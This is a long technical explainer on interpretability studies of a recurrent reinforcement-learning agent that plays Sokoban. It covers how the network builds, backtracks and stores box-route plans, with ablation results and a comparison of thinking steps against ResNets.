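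To observe the competition, they built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target: down then right, and right then down. They number timesteps and ticks from zero, but the numbers here start from one.

By the second tick of the first timestep, the box channels show both routes, mostly because of the encoder, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box. The network has to choose its first action after the third tick, before it has settled on a route. The agent acts, a new observation arrives, and the network carries both half-strength routes into the second timestep. At the third tick of that timestep, the sixth overall, "down" becomes the stronger direction at the box. The extension kernels continue to extend the path until the second tick of the third timestep.

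A toy calculation gives a feel for why this takes so long. Let $d_n$ and $r_n$ be the strengths of "down" and "right" at the box after tick $n$, and let each support itself and inhibit the other:

$$d_{n+1} = 1.25\,d_n - 0.3\,r_n, \qquad r_{n+1} = 1.15\,r_n - 0.3\,d_n$$

These numbers are invented to make the contest end at about the right tick. They are realistic only in that "down" supports itself slightly more than "right" does. This difference breaks the tie in the trained network.

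| Tick | Timestep | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1, then first action | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 2, then second action | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The lead has to build up from zero. If the network restarted from 0.50 and 0.50 at tick 4, it would reach only 0.47 and 0.35 by the second action, and would be no closer to a decision than it was at the first.

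The same reasoning applies to the real level. If the first action doesn't move the box, the second observation shows the same box, target and walls as the first, and three ticks were not enough to decide between the routes. So the decision at the sixth tick must depend on computation from the previous timestep. Leaving the route undecided does little harm while the agent is only walking towards the box, but it matters a lot if the next action is a push that the agent can't undo.

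To confirm the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Neither route then suppressed the other, and both stayed active.

Another of their levels shows that the hidden state can change which route the network chooses. One route to the target was 13 squares long and the other 7, and the experimenters wrote both into the starting state with the last two arrows missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one because it reached the target with a higher activation. When the experimenters left three arrows missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. So the network tends to keep whichever valid route is finished first, and if both finish together, a difference in activation can decide between them. It normally chooses short routes because a path grows by one square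 per convolution, so shorter paths are finished sooner. In the first test, the experimenters had already written in most of the long route, and the network ended up with a worse plan than it would usually find by itself.

Small details can also decide a close contest between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan wins, for reasons unrelated to which plan is best.

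### Backing out of a dead end

Straight extension is a good first guess, but it can lead into a wall. The network then needs some way to withdraw a path that it has already drawn, and it uses the extension kernels for this too. A kernel that passes on a fraction $w$ of a positive activation $v$ also passes on a fraction $w$ of a negative one:

$$w \cdot (+v) = +wv, \qquad w \cdot (-v) = -wv$$

So when one end of a path turns negative, the kernels spread the negative value along the path, square by square, and cancel it. A path that grew backward from a target fails at its far end, and the forward kernels carry the bad news back towards the target. (In channels that mark planned moves with negative values, all the signs are reversed.)

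Taufeeque and colleagues traced this through a 20×20 level. A path grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue up or turn left. The box will travel the path in the opposite direction, so the upward branch belongs to the box-down channel and the left branch to the box-right channel. The linear kernel is stronger, so the path continued up. It hit a wall, turned left, and hit a second wall.

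At the second wall, the output gate of the box-right channel became strongly negative. The negative value travelled back along the path to the first wall and weakened the box-down arrow at the junction, which let the box-right arrow there activate. The path then grew in the new direction until it met the piece coming from the box, completing a correct plan for the level. The plots of the collision come from the sixth timestep, or the seventeenth tick. A network that started from nothing at every timestep could not have reached the dead end or recovered from it.

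When the experimenters replaced the negative activations near the second wall with their absolute values, the path no longer retreated, and the network tried to join the two pieces straight through the wall.

They then ran the same edit on 512 levels, at moments when a planned square's activation fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the planned square kept its activation. This worked in 85.1 ± 5.0% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 ± 3.3% for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, such as running the winner-takes-all contest and avoiding deadlocks. They expect the short-term figure would be higher without those cases.

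The test is somewhat generous, however, because changing a neighbour from $-v$ to $+v$ removes a negative contribution of $wv$ and also adds a positive one of the same size. Some squares may have kept their activation because of the added support. Setting the neighbour to zero would have tested the removal alone. The experimenters also looked only at drops that followed a negative neighbour, so we can't tell from the figures what share of all abandoned plans the network abandons in this way. Backtracking in the long-term channels still seems well supported, since the single case, the weights and the larger test agree. The support seems weaker for short-term channels, where negative neighbours explain about half of the drops that the team examined.

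### From the plan to the next move

To turn a finished box plan into a move, the network first copies it into the agent-movement channels with a shift of one square, because an agent that pushes a box down stands directly above it. The agent channels' own extension kernels, which stop at the agent and at the boxes, fill in the walk from the agent to the box. This fits Bush and colleagues' guess that the network plans the pushes first and adds the walking afterwards. The grid next-action channels then pick out the one arrow at the agent's square, partly by subtracting the box channels from the agent channels, and pass it to the pooled next-action channels.

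After the move, the plan still contains the arrow for that move, and the network removes it at the first tick of the next timestep. The merged encoder filters respond to the agent and the boxes in their new positions, often with the opposite sign to the plan, which cancels the arrow. The stopping signals that keep a path from running past a box also keep the backward extension kernels from redrawing the arrow. As the agent works through the level, the stored plan gets shorter from the front.

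When two boxes will leave the same square in different directions, the network also has to move the later push from a long-term channel to a short-term one. In the earlier example with two boxes, the later push off (3,4) is stored only in a long-term channel until the agent has pushed the first box off that square. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this transfer in cases where one box goes right first and another goes down later.

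The long-term box-down channel feeds the output gate $o$ of the short-term box-down channel at this square throughout. But the short-term box-right channel makes a large negative contribution to the short-term box-down channel's gate $j$, which controls how much new content enters the cell state. Little content enters, so the output stays small however strongly the long-term channel drives $o$. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the box-right arrow disappears, and so does its negative contribution. Gate $j$ then opens, and the later push becomes the current plan for that square. With made-up numbers, if the long-term channel adds 2 to the input of $j$ and the box-right channel subtracts 5, then $j = \sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$ before the push and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ after it.

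The evidence for this explanation comes from contributions to the gates, averaged over many squares. This is weaker evidence than showing that the transfer fails when the connection is cut. The long-term activation also falls after the first push in the averages for the other directions, except "up".

### Plans that experimenters write in

The network redraws and corrects its plan at every tick, so it probably doesn't keep everything that someone writes into its state. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they stopped enforcing an inferior plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it, as when it abandoned a detour on the nearly empty level. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every timestep, so their high success rates don't show how long the network would have kept the new route without the repeated edits.

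The mechanisms above suggest why an edit to a single square fades once the experimenters stop renewing it. The encoded board enters every layer at every tick, nine times per timestep, and each time it supports paths that fit the actual boxes and targets. Arrows on neighbouring squares also extend into the edited square and compete with the new arrow there.

The FAR.AI team offers a less impressive explanation of its result. The edits left the old plan in place on all the other squares, so the agent may just have gone back to those arrows. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to write a complete inferior route into the state, erase the old one, and test whether the network still recovered the better route.

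When two plans are equally good, an edit can have a lasting effect. In a level with two equivalent walking routes, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, turned round, and went left. After an edit at the first timestep alone, it went right and kept going. A similar edit for the left route also had a lasting effect. Because nothing on the board favours the other route, a small edit at the start is enough to settle a choice that the unedited network settled only after several wasted steps.

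### Paths longer than any in training

The network's convolutional core can run on a board of any size, but its output layers accept only 10×10 boards. For larger boards, the FAR.AI team replaced these layers with probes that read the next action at each square, and combined the readings into one choice. On medium levels, the replacement agreed with the original layers 77.9% of the time. With it, and without further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than ten squares on both sides, all taken from public collections. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10×10.

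The network failed on some large levels that look easy. In the team's zig-zag levels, the agent has to push boxes from left to right through a series of long vertical lanes. The path is long but requires few decisions. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. On the larger boards, it got boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the path.

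A likely reason is that activations in the path channels weakened with distance. On a 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels (the filters $L_q$ and $M_q$, which act on the outputs of the layer below and of the layer itself) by 1.2. The altered network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40, whereas the original had failed on the dead-end level at 30×30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

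A simple model shows how a path can fade in a way that no amount of waiting repairs. Let the encoder hold the first square of a path at strength $A_0$, and let every further square receive $g$ times the strength of the one before it. Once the signal has arrived, the square $k$ steps along the path has the strength

$$A_k = g^k A_0$$

Time does not appear in this formula, so more ticks let the signal reach more squares but don't strengthen it at squares it has already reached. With $g = 0.8$, an illustrative value, the signal fifteen steps along has 3.5% of its original strength. Multiplying $g$ by 1.2 gives 0.96, which raises that to 54%. Multiplying $g$ by 1.4 instead gives 1.12, so activations grow with distance until the gates saturate, and wrong paths grow as readily as right ones. This would account for all three results, and it suggests that some fading is useful because it lets the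 network drop bad paths.

Fading explains the failures on the zig-zag levels much better than a lack of time does, because scaling up the kernels helped and adding timesteps didn't. The replacement output layers are probably not to blame, since changing only the core was enough to solve these levels. The plots show that the plan weakens as it spreads from square to square, but it might also weaken at a fixed square as time passes. The scaled kernels affect both kinds of fading, since they extend paths and also maintain what is already in the state. Writing a long, complete path into the state and leaving the board unchanged would show how much is lost through time alone.

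Other large levels do seem to need time. The network solved one level from XSokoban, a collection of large and difficult puzzles, only with 128 thinking steps, and another large level only with 32 or more. It solved a third with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more, so further computation can also make a good enough plan worse.

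## What is lost when the carried state is erased

On hard levels, the network takes several timesteps to build and correct a plan, so it uses the state it carries over. It might not need that state much on easy levels, where it could perhaps rebuild a lost plan within the nine layers of a single timestep. We can estimate how much the network depends on the state by erasing parts of it in a trained network, or by training a network that never has one.

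### Erasing what a channel has accumulated

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used the gentler ablation described earlier to erase the history of selected channels. Call the selected channels $a$ and all the others $b$. Normally, the network computes both from their previous values and the observation:

$$(a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}) = g\big((a_{t-2}, b_{t-2}),\, x_{t-1}\big)$$

For the ablation, the experimenters set the old value of $a$ to zero and recompute it from the previous observation. The network then goes on to the current timestep with the recomputed value $\tilde a$ in place of the original:

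$$\tilde a_{t-1} = \text{the } a \text{ part of } g\big((0, b_{t-2}),\, x_{t-1}\big), \qquad s_t = g\big((\tilde a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}),\, x_t\big)$$

The paper describes the procedure in only a couple of sentences, but this is the natural reading of it. The paper calls it a single-step cache ablation because the channel never holds more than one timestep of stored work, however long the episode has lasted. The stored timestep and the current one have three ticks each, which makes six in total. The network in the earlier example settled on one of two equal routes at the sixth tick, so it could just about do this under the ablation. It could not have backed out of the dead end it ran into at the seventeenth tick.

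On medium levels, the ablation had these effects:

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8% | about 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4% | about 45% |
| Non-path channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9% | about 69% |

The drops appear to be relative to the unaltered network's solve rate. In another experiment in the same paper, a drop of 100% means that the network solved nothing, but the network normally solves 76.6% of these levels, so its solve rate could not fall by 100 percentage points. The last column applies the drops to the 76.6% rate.

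Erasing path channels did four times as much damage as erasing the same number of non-path channels. The non-path channels serve as a control for how much harm the procedure does when the network can quickly rebuild most of what is erased. For example, the target squares are visible on the board, and the network recomputes the next move at each timestep.

The network has several channels for the same direction, such as its six box-down channels, and these seem to serve different functions rather than act as backups. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) caused 72% of the full loss. If the channels were backups, this would usually have left a working copy of most directions, and the loss would have been small. Different functions would make sense if the channels sit in different layers and cover different time horizons.

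The 57.6% estimate of the stored plan's contribution could be too high or too low. The other 37 channels kept their history, and some of the unlabelled ones may hold parts of the plan. The paper also doesn't specify whether the experimenters reset the matching cell-state values. The estimate is too low if parts of the plan survived in either place. It could be too high because training never exposed the network to a state in which the path channels are always one timestep old while everything else has built up over many timesteps, and some of the loss may come from this mismatch.

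An agent that forgets may also fail because it can't stick to a decision. Suppose it can go round a wall to the left or to the right, and the two routes are equally good. It takes a step to the left, forgets that it had chosen left, and finds that the right-hand route now looks slightly better. If an agent with no memory always takes its most probable action and returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same loop until time runs out. Such an agent lacks a very small piece of stored computation, the choice between two plans, though it may be able to recompute either plan. One could check how often this happens by counting how many of the newly failed levels end in a loop and how many end with a stuck box.

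### Why the memory cell matters less than the output

People usually think of the cell state $c$ as the memory of an LSTM. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing one quantity at a time with its average, in all three layers, at the first tick of every timestep:

| Replaced by its average | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Forget gate $f$ | 2.66% |
| Cell state $c$ | 21.28% |
| Output $h$ | 100% |
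| Gate $i$, $j$ or $o$ | 100% for each |

Without the carried cell state, the first tick reduces to

$$c_{\text{new}} \approx \mu + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant. Information from the previous timestep can now enter only through the old output $h$, which feeds the gates. This turns out to be enough for most levels that the network can solve.

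One reason is that $h$ already contains much of what is in $c$, because the layer computes it as $o \odot \tanh(c)$. The two also look very similar when plotted. A second reason is that the old cell state can only store a plan, while the old output can also be used to develop it. The term $f \odot c_{\text{old}}$ multiplies every number by its own factor and leaves it on the same square and in the same channel. The old output goes through 3×3 kernels, so it can affect neighbouring squares and other channels. The network needs this to extend a path, turn it, cancel it or let two directions compete. The old output can also keep an arrow where it is, if the kernel from a channel to itself passes the activation on.

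Guez and colleagues had earlier trained a network without any cell state. Their simplified module keeps an output gate and computes $h$ directly, with half as many parameters. It performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM on Sokoban, although they suspected that the gap could be larger in other domains. Without any gates, training became unstable. The trained FAR.AI network, by contrast, loses about a fifth of its medium levels when its carried cell state is erased. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different levels, but it illustrates a general problem with ablations, which measure how much a trained network relies on a part and can overstate how much the task requires it.

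The total collapse without $h$ is less informative than it looks. Replacing any one of the gates $i$, $j$ and $o$ with its average also brings the solve rate to zero, even though the gates store nothing between timesteps and the network recomputes them at every tick. Fixing a gate blocks some information from $h$, but it also blocks information from the board. In addition, the average of a box-right channel over thousands of boards is a faint blur of arrows that fits none of them, and the network has only two more ticks to recover from it before it must move. At least part of the collapse therefore probably comes from activations that never occurred in training. The cache ablation is more informative, and in it the network still solved some levels even with all 59 path channels erased.

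### Networks that never had a state to lose

The simplest example is the network that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels, a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every timestep. With one layer, one tick and an empty state, the recurrent core reduces to

$$h = o \odot \tanh(i \odot j)$$

where all three gates depend on the current board alone. The top-down connection and pool-and-inject have nothing to deliver, because there is no earlier tick. So the network that solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels was in effect a shallow feedforward one.

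The medium levels look like a better test, but selecting them by this network's failures causes a problem of its own. If the network solves a level with probability $p$ per attempt, and the ten attempts are independent, the level gets into the set with probability

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

This is 35% for $p = 0.1$ and only 0.1% for $p = 0.5$. The medium set therefore consists mostly of levels that one particular network without memory almost never solves. Other networks without memory may well fail on some of the same levels, in which case the set is biased against them.

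For a stronger opponent, Guez and colleagues trained a large ResNet, in which blocks of layers add corrections to a running result. These are their results on unfiltered levels, together with those of a plain convolutional network and of a stack of ordinary LSTMs:

| Network | Carries a state | Solved after 20 million timesteps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | 80% | 99% |
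| ResNet | no | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | no | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM(3,3) | yes | 5% | 74% |

The LSTM stack carries a state but comes last by a wide margin. It flattens the board into a list, so its state has no grid on which to represent a path. In this game, a carried state evidently helps little unless it preserves the board's layout.

The early lead of 80% to 14% is large, but it mostly reflects how fast the networks learn. The plain convolutional network was also ahead of the ResNet at that point, though neither has memory. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the winner-takes-all connections in the FAR.AI network had reached their final pattern by about 19 million timesteps, less than 1% of training, so it seems a DRC network can learn some of its planning machinery very early.

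For their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained both kinds of network for twice as long and also tested them on medium levels:

| Training timesteps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
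| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

After equal training, DRC(3,3) is far ahead of the ResNet on medium levels. The networks can also be compared at points in training when they were equally good on unfiltered levels, and the table contains two exact matches. When both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC network 47.9%. When both solved 97.9%, the ResNet solved 59.4% and the DRC network 66.6%. If carrying a plan over helped especially with hard levels, one would expect the DRC network to be ahead both times, but it was ahead only in the second comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly report that, more generally, ResNets and DRC networks that do about equally well on easier sets also do about equally well on harder ones.

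The ResNet needed ten times as much training to reach the first match and four times as much to reach the second, which suggests that much of the recurrent network's advantage lies in learning faster. The carried state could be the cause, because a network that can continue its work at the next timestep doesn't have to learn to finish a long plan in one pass. Something else about the architecture could also explain the difference.

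### What else differs between the networks

Neither size nor depth within a timestep explains the DRC network's lead over the ResNet. FAR.AI's ResNet is larger, with 3.07 million parameters to the DRC network's 1.29 million. (Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million and 2.0 million, but some of their parameter counts are misprints.) The ResNet is also deeper, with 27 convolutional layers in a row, in nine blocks of three, while the DRC network has nine recurrent layers. The two FAR.AI networks do similar amounts of computation before each move, about 1.4 million multiplications per square of the board by a rough count from the layer sizes.

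The DRC network has other advantages, though, and would keep most of them if its state were reset at every timestep. It has gates, receives the encoded board again at every layer, and uses the same three layers three times. This reuse could matter a lot for planning. A kernel that extends a path by one square is useful at every tick, and the DRC network has to learn it only once per layer, whereas a ResNet has to learn it separately at every depth where the kernel is needed.

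The training set-up is a smaller worry. Taufeeque and colleagues used the same settings for both networks and had tuned them on both. But both networks were still improving on medium levels after two billion timesteps, and the ResNet was improving faster. It gained 9.4 points over the last billion timesteps, while the other network gained 6.2, so the final gap of 17 points might have shrunk further with more training.

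A carried state also isn't always enough. The FAR.AI team trained a DRC(1,1) that keeps its state, and it did worse than the ResNet on medium levels. Its training was unstable and its learning curve didn't match DeepMind's, so this result deserves less weight than the others. Still, an agent has to move at every timestep, and with only one recurrent layer per timestep, it may get a box stuck before its plan is ready.

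### Finding a plan does not show that it was stored

ResNets also have plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on their ResNet, and it could predict a move 50 timesteps ahead with about 80% accuracy. When they trained a separate probe on each layer, the F1 score rose through the early layers to 63.9%. The probe that read all layers together scored 84.5%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The plan was as good at the first timestep as at later ones.

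Bush and colleagues studied a different ResNet, with 24 blocks, and found what looks like the same kind of planning within a single pass. Their box probe improved until about the tenth block and their agent probe until about the sixteenth, which suggests that this network, too, plans the pushes before the walking. In one level, the plan at the first block sent two boxes to the same target. By the tenth block, the plan reserved that target for the only box that could not go anywhere else and sent its neighbour to another one. Interventions at the first block could also steer both the agent and the boxes onto longer routes, though the experimenters had to scale the probe vectors by a factor of four.

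A network can represent a plan, revise it and act on it without carrying anything from one timestep to the next. Probes and interventions on a DRC network show that it has a plan and uses it, but their results would be much the same if the network rebuilt the whole plan before every move.

How long a plan takes to form helps show what is carried over. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs through them only once per timestep, like an ordinary recurrent network. After 100 million timesteps, it solved 94.2% of unseen unfiltered levels. Probes could clearly read box directions in layers 6 to 8 and agent directions in layers 8 and 9. Edits to box routes worked best in layer 6, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8, so the later layers may mostly hold copies of a decision the network has already made.

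DRC(9,1) took more timesteps to form a plan than DRC(3,3) did, probably because each layer gets only one update before the agent has to move. A path in layers 6 to 8 can then grow by only a few squares before the network has to continue it at the next timestep. This doesn't seem to hurt final performance. When Guez and colleagues trained both designs directly on medium levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but finished ahead, at 94% against 91.5%.

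To measure how much of a plan is stored, one could apply the same probe $m$ to the normal state and to a state that the network builds from the current board alone:

$$m\big(g(s_{t-1}, x_t)\big) \quad \text{compared with} \quad m\big(g(s_0, x_t)\big)$$

$s_0$ is the empty state with which the network begins every episode. Any information that the probe can read only from the first comes from earlier timesteps. This ablation puts the network in a less unusual situation than the other ablations do, because a board halfway through a level could be the opening board of another level, and the network has processed many opening boards starting from $s_0$. The main difference is that a mid-level board may already have some boxes on their targets.

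### The comparison that would settle the size of the effect

The same full reset, applied at every timestep, would allow a much cleaner test of performance than a ResNet does. It takes two copies of DRC(3,3) with the same training, except that the second copy has its state reset at every timestep from the beginning. Let $A$ be the solve rate of the first copy when it plays normally, $B$ its solve rate when the experimenters reset its state during testing only, and $C$ the solve rate of the second copy. Then

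$$A - B = (A - C) + (C - B)$$

The left-hand side measures how much the trained network relies on its carried state. The first term on the right is the benefit of carrying a state for an agent that could have learned to do without it, and the second is the performance lost by never having learned to. The 57.6% from the cache ablation combines the two. The test levels should not be filtered by any network. One could instead select them by the length of their shortest solution, which A\* can find.

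One would then retrain the second copy with more ticks per timestep. Since the board shows everything the network needs to plan, the gap should close once the network has enough computation to build its whole plan before each move. If it took twelve ticks to match the normal network's three, the carried state would save nine ticks per timestep. If the gap remained however many ticks the network had, the carried state would have to do something besides save computation, most likely keep the agent to one of two equally good plans.

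## What the network does with extra time on an unchanged board

A change that improves a network's play has fewer possible explanations than one that makes it worse. Guez and colleagues looked for such an improvement in 2019 by holding trained agents still for the first few timesteps of each level. Taufeeque and colleagues later called these timesteps thinking steps. At each one, the network receives the opening board again, runs its three ticks and chooses an action, but the experimenters don't carry it out.

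With $k$ thinking steps on the opening board $x_1$, the agent makes its first real move from the state

$$s = \underbrace{g(\dots g(g}_{k+1 \text{ times}}(s_0, x_1), x_1) \dots, x_1)$$

Six thinking steps give the network 21 ticks before its first move instead of 3, and a chain of 63 layers instead of 9. After the first pass, there is nothing new on the board to remember. The network could count the repeats, but the count wouldn't help it solve the level. If the agent then solves levels that it otherwise fails, it must have continued its earlier work from one timestep to the next. A ResNet can't benefit from the extra steps because it carries no state.

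### How many more levels the agent solves

Guez and colleagues took networks trained on unfiltered levels and gave them up to ten thinking steps on medium levels. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels, and the DRC networks' success rate rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM did not improve, but it is a weak control because such networks play Sokoban badly and may have had no useful plans to continue.

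In the FAR.AI replication, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also sorted the levels by outcome at six steps. Adding up their categories gives:

| | Solved with six thinking steps | Not solved with six thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved without** | 74.40% | 2.23% |
| **Not solved without** | 6.87% | 16.50% |

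With six thinking steps, the success rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3%, a net gain of 4.64 points. This confirms that the 4.7-point gain is for six steps, not for ten, the most that Guez and colleagues used.

With the extra time, the agent solved 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because any small change to the state can switch the agent between two closely matched plans, turning a failure into a success or the reverse. The net gain is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 6.87% of levels newly solved.

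The agent solved 18.98% of all levels both with and without thinking steps but earned more reward with them, and it solved another 5.26% both ways but earned less reward with them. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps walked back and forth several times before it pushed anything. With six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box.

The effect is probably larger on these test levels than it would be on typical ones. The medium set consists of levels that a small network without memory failed to solve, and further computation is more likely to help on such levels. The FAR.AI network already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so thinking steps could add at most 0.7 percentage points there.

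### How the plan changes during the wait

Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose with the number of ticks, for both agent and box directions and in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same with their box-direction probe. The plan also got longer, measured either by the total length of the arrow chains that start at boxes or by the number of squares with an arrow. Wrong arrows lower the F1 score, so its rise suggests that the network wasn't just filling the board with them.

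Taufeeque and colleagues didn't train their probe on the first five timesteps of an episode, which could explain part of the rise they measured. Bush and colleagues don't mention excluding those timesteps and still found a rise.

A more serious problem is that the F1 score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does. An agent that settles on a terrible plan and follows it would get a perfect score. If two routes are equally good, the score will rise once the network picks one, even though the plan is no better. A rising score therefore shows that the network is settling on what it will do, but the plan may not be improving.

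The solve rates address much of this objection because they are measured by the rules of Sokoban, without the probe. Bush and colleagues found that their agent, too, solved more levels with thinking steps, both on 1,000 medium levels and on 1,000 hard ones. The extra computation therefore leads to better play, but solve rates can't show that the agent plays better because the decoded plan has improved.

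The best evidence for that link comes from the 200 corridor levels that the agent failed without an edit to its plan. With thinking steps, it solved the vast majority of them without an edit, so waiting can have much the same effect as writing in a missing arrow. Bush and colleagues also watched the plan change during the wait in similar levels. At first, the agent planned to push the nearby box straight onto the target at the corridor's mouth. Meanwhile, a path grew backward from the box at the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the mouth, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box out of the way.

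If the path has to grow through the whole corridor, a longer corridor should take more time. Bush and colleagues tested this with 80 levels at each of four lengths:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The paper once gives the second length as 4, but 6 fits its description of the levels. Each additional thinking step covers about four more squares, fewer than the nine a signal could cross in nine layers.

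These results also make it less likely that the network, which starts every level with an empty state, just needs a few timesteps for its activations to reach their usual range. That should take about as long for a short corridor as for a long one.

A measure of plan quality that doesn't depend on the agent's later behaviour would still be useful. After each tick, one could follow the box arrows from each box and count how many boxes reach separate targets without hitting a wall. This count would ignore the order of the pushes and the walking between them, but a plan couldn't score well just because the agent later followed it.

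### Which levels need the time

Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. Levels that needed more steps tended to have longer optimal solutions, which fits with paths growing a few squares at a time. The smaller DRC(1,1) also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the additional levels did not have longer solutions on average as the number of steps increased. Its plans are mostly short-term and seem to stay that way with extra time.

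Extra thinking steps also help on levels where placing the first box too soon can block the rest. On levels that the agent failed without thinking steps but solved with six, it pushed its first box onto a target about four timesteps too early when it failed. In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps first moves box C one square to the right, then tries to push box A to its target and blocks the way for box B. With thinking steps, it delivers A first, which leaves room for B and then C.

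The four-timestep figure needs careful interpretation because it compares failed runs with successful ones, and failed runs may contain more hasty pushes even if the extra time helped for some other reason. A result from DRC(1,1) also supports the same explanation. With more thinking steps, the network placed its first three boxes later and its last box earlier, as expected if it gave up some quick early placements for a better overall solution.

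Even without thinking steps, the FAR.AI agent takes more than six timesteps to place its first box, on average across all levels. It usually has to walk to the box and push it some distance, and the network keeps planning on the way. This helps explain why extra time adds only 4.7 points, while erasing the history of the path channels makes the network fail more than half of the levels it otherwise solves. The agent normally uses its stored plan as it moves, and thinking steps only let it do some of the planning beforehand. They matter most when the agent would otherwise make a push in its first few moves that leaves the level unsolvable.

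Taufeeque and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the number of thinking steps the network needs for a level and the number of nodes, or positions, that A\*, an ordinary search program, must expand to solve it. Their version of A\* estimates the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. It therefore expands many positions when this estimate is misleading, for instance when two boxes have the same nearest target or when a box has to make a detour. The network seems to need time mainly to extend paths and resolve conflicts between them, so a long route with few choices can be slow for the network and easy for A\*.

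Taufeeque and colleagues count the weak correlation as low-confidence evidence that the network doesn't search by generating and comparing whole plans. The correlation is only slight evidence for this, because a program that searched with a better estimate than A\*'s would also have difficulty with different levels than A\* does, and because A\* has to guarantee the shortest solution, while the network doesn't.

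### When the ability appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of thinking steps during training by subtracting the success rate with no thinking steps from the rate with eight. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million timesteps, or 3.5% of the training run. It grew a little more until about 200 million timesteps, then stayed stable on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

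They speculate that the network gets better at deciding when to think on medium levels, which would make forced waiting less necessary. But the decline could also reflect the smaller number of failed levels left for thinking steps to solve. The share of medium levels that the network fails without thinking steps fell from 52.1% after 100 million timesteps to 23.4% at the end. If thinking steps always solved the same fraction of these levels, the gain would have shrunk by more than half. Hard levels leave more room for improvement, so the decline should be smaller there. Plotting the fraction of failed levels that thinking steps solve, instead of the difference in success rates, would help separate the two explanations.

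To study the start of training more closely, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million timesteps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each copy and tested the copy on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five thinking steps. Copies tended to solve more additional levels with the thinking steps when the probes could read their plans more accurately, and also when their plans improved more between the first tick and the fifteenth.

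This is what one would expect if the network uses the extra time to work on the plan that the probes read. But the correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost everything about a network improves early in training, so even two unrelated abilities would rise together. Bush and colleagues also counted the levels gained without subtracting those lost. Counting that way would make the benefit in the finished FAR.AI network look almost 50% larger (6.87 points instead of 4.64). It could be more misleading for an early copy that plays erratically, since any disturbance to its state would make it gain some levels and lose others.

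### Why more waiting can hurt

Suppose the network finished its plan and then held it. The state would reach a fixed point $s^*$, where another timestep on the same board changes nothing:

$$s^* = g(s^*, x_1)$$

The success rate falls slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. If the network's state had stopped changing by then, extra steps would make no difference and the rate would level off. Unless the fall is noise, the state must still be changing on some levels after 48 ticks, and some of the changes make a good plan worse.

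Bush and colleagues saw something similar in levels where they had removed the agent. Nothing can move in such a level, so the network receives the same board at every timestep. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the plan disappeared completely after many timesteps. They have no explanation for this. A level without an agent is also a stranger situation than a short wait, so the plan may disappear for reasons that don't apply in normal levels.

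One possible reason for the decline is how the network was trained. In normal play, the board changes with almost every move, so the network rarely has to keep a finished plan while nothing happens. The training signal also reaches back only 20 timesteps, so it does not directly train the network to keep a plan stable for longer. If this is the cause, training with thinking steps of random length should remove the decline.

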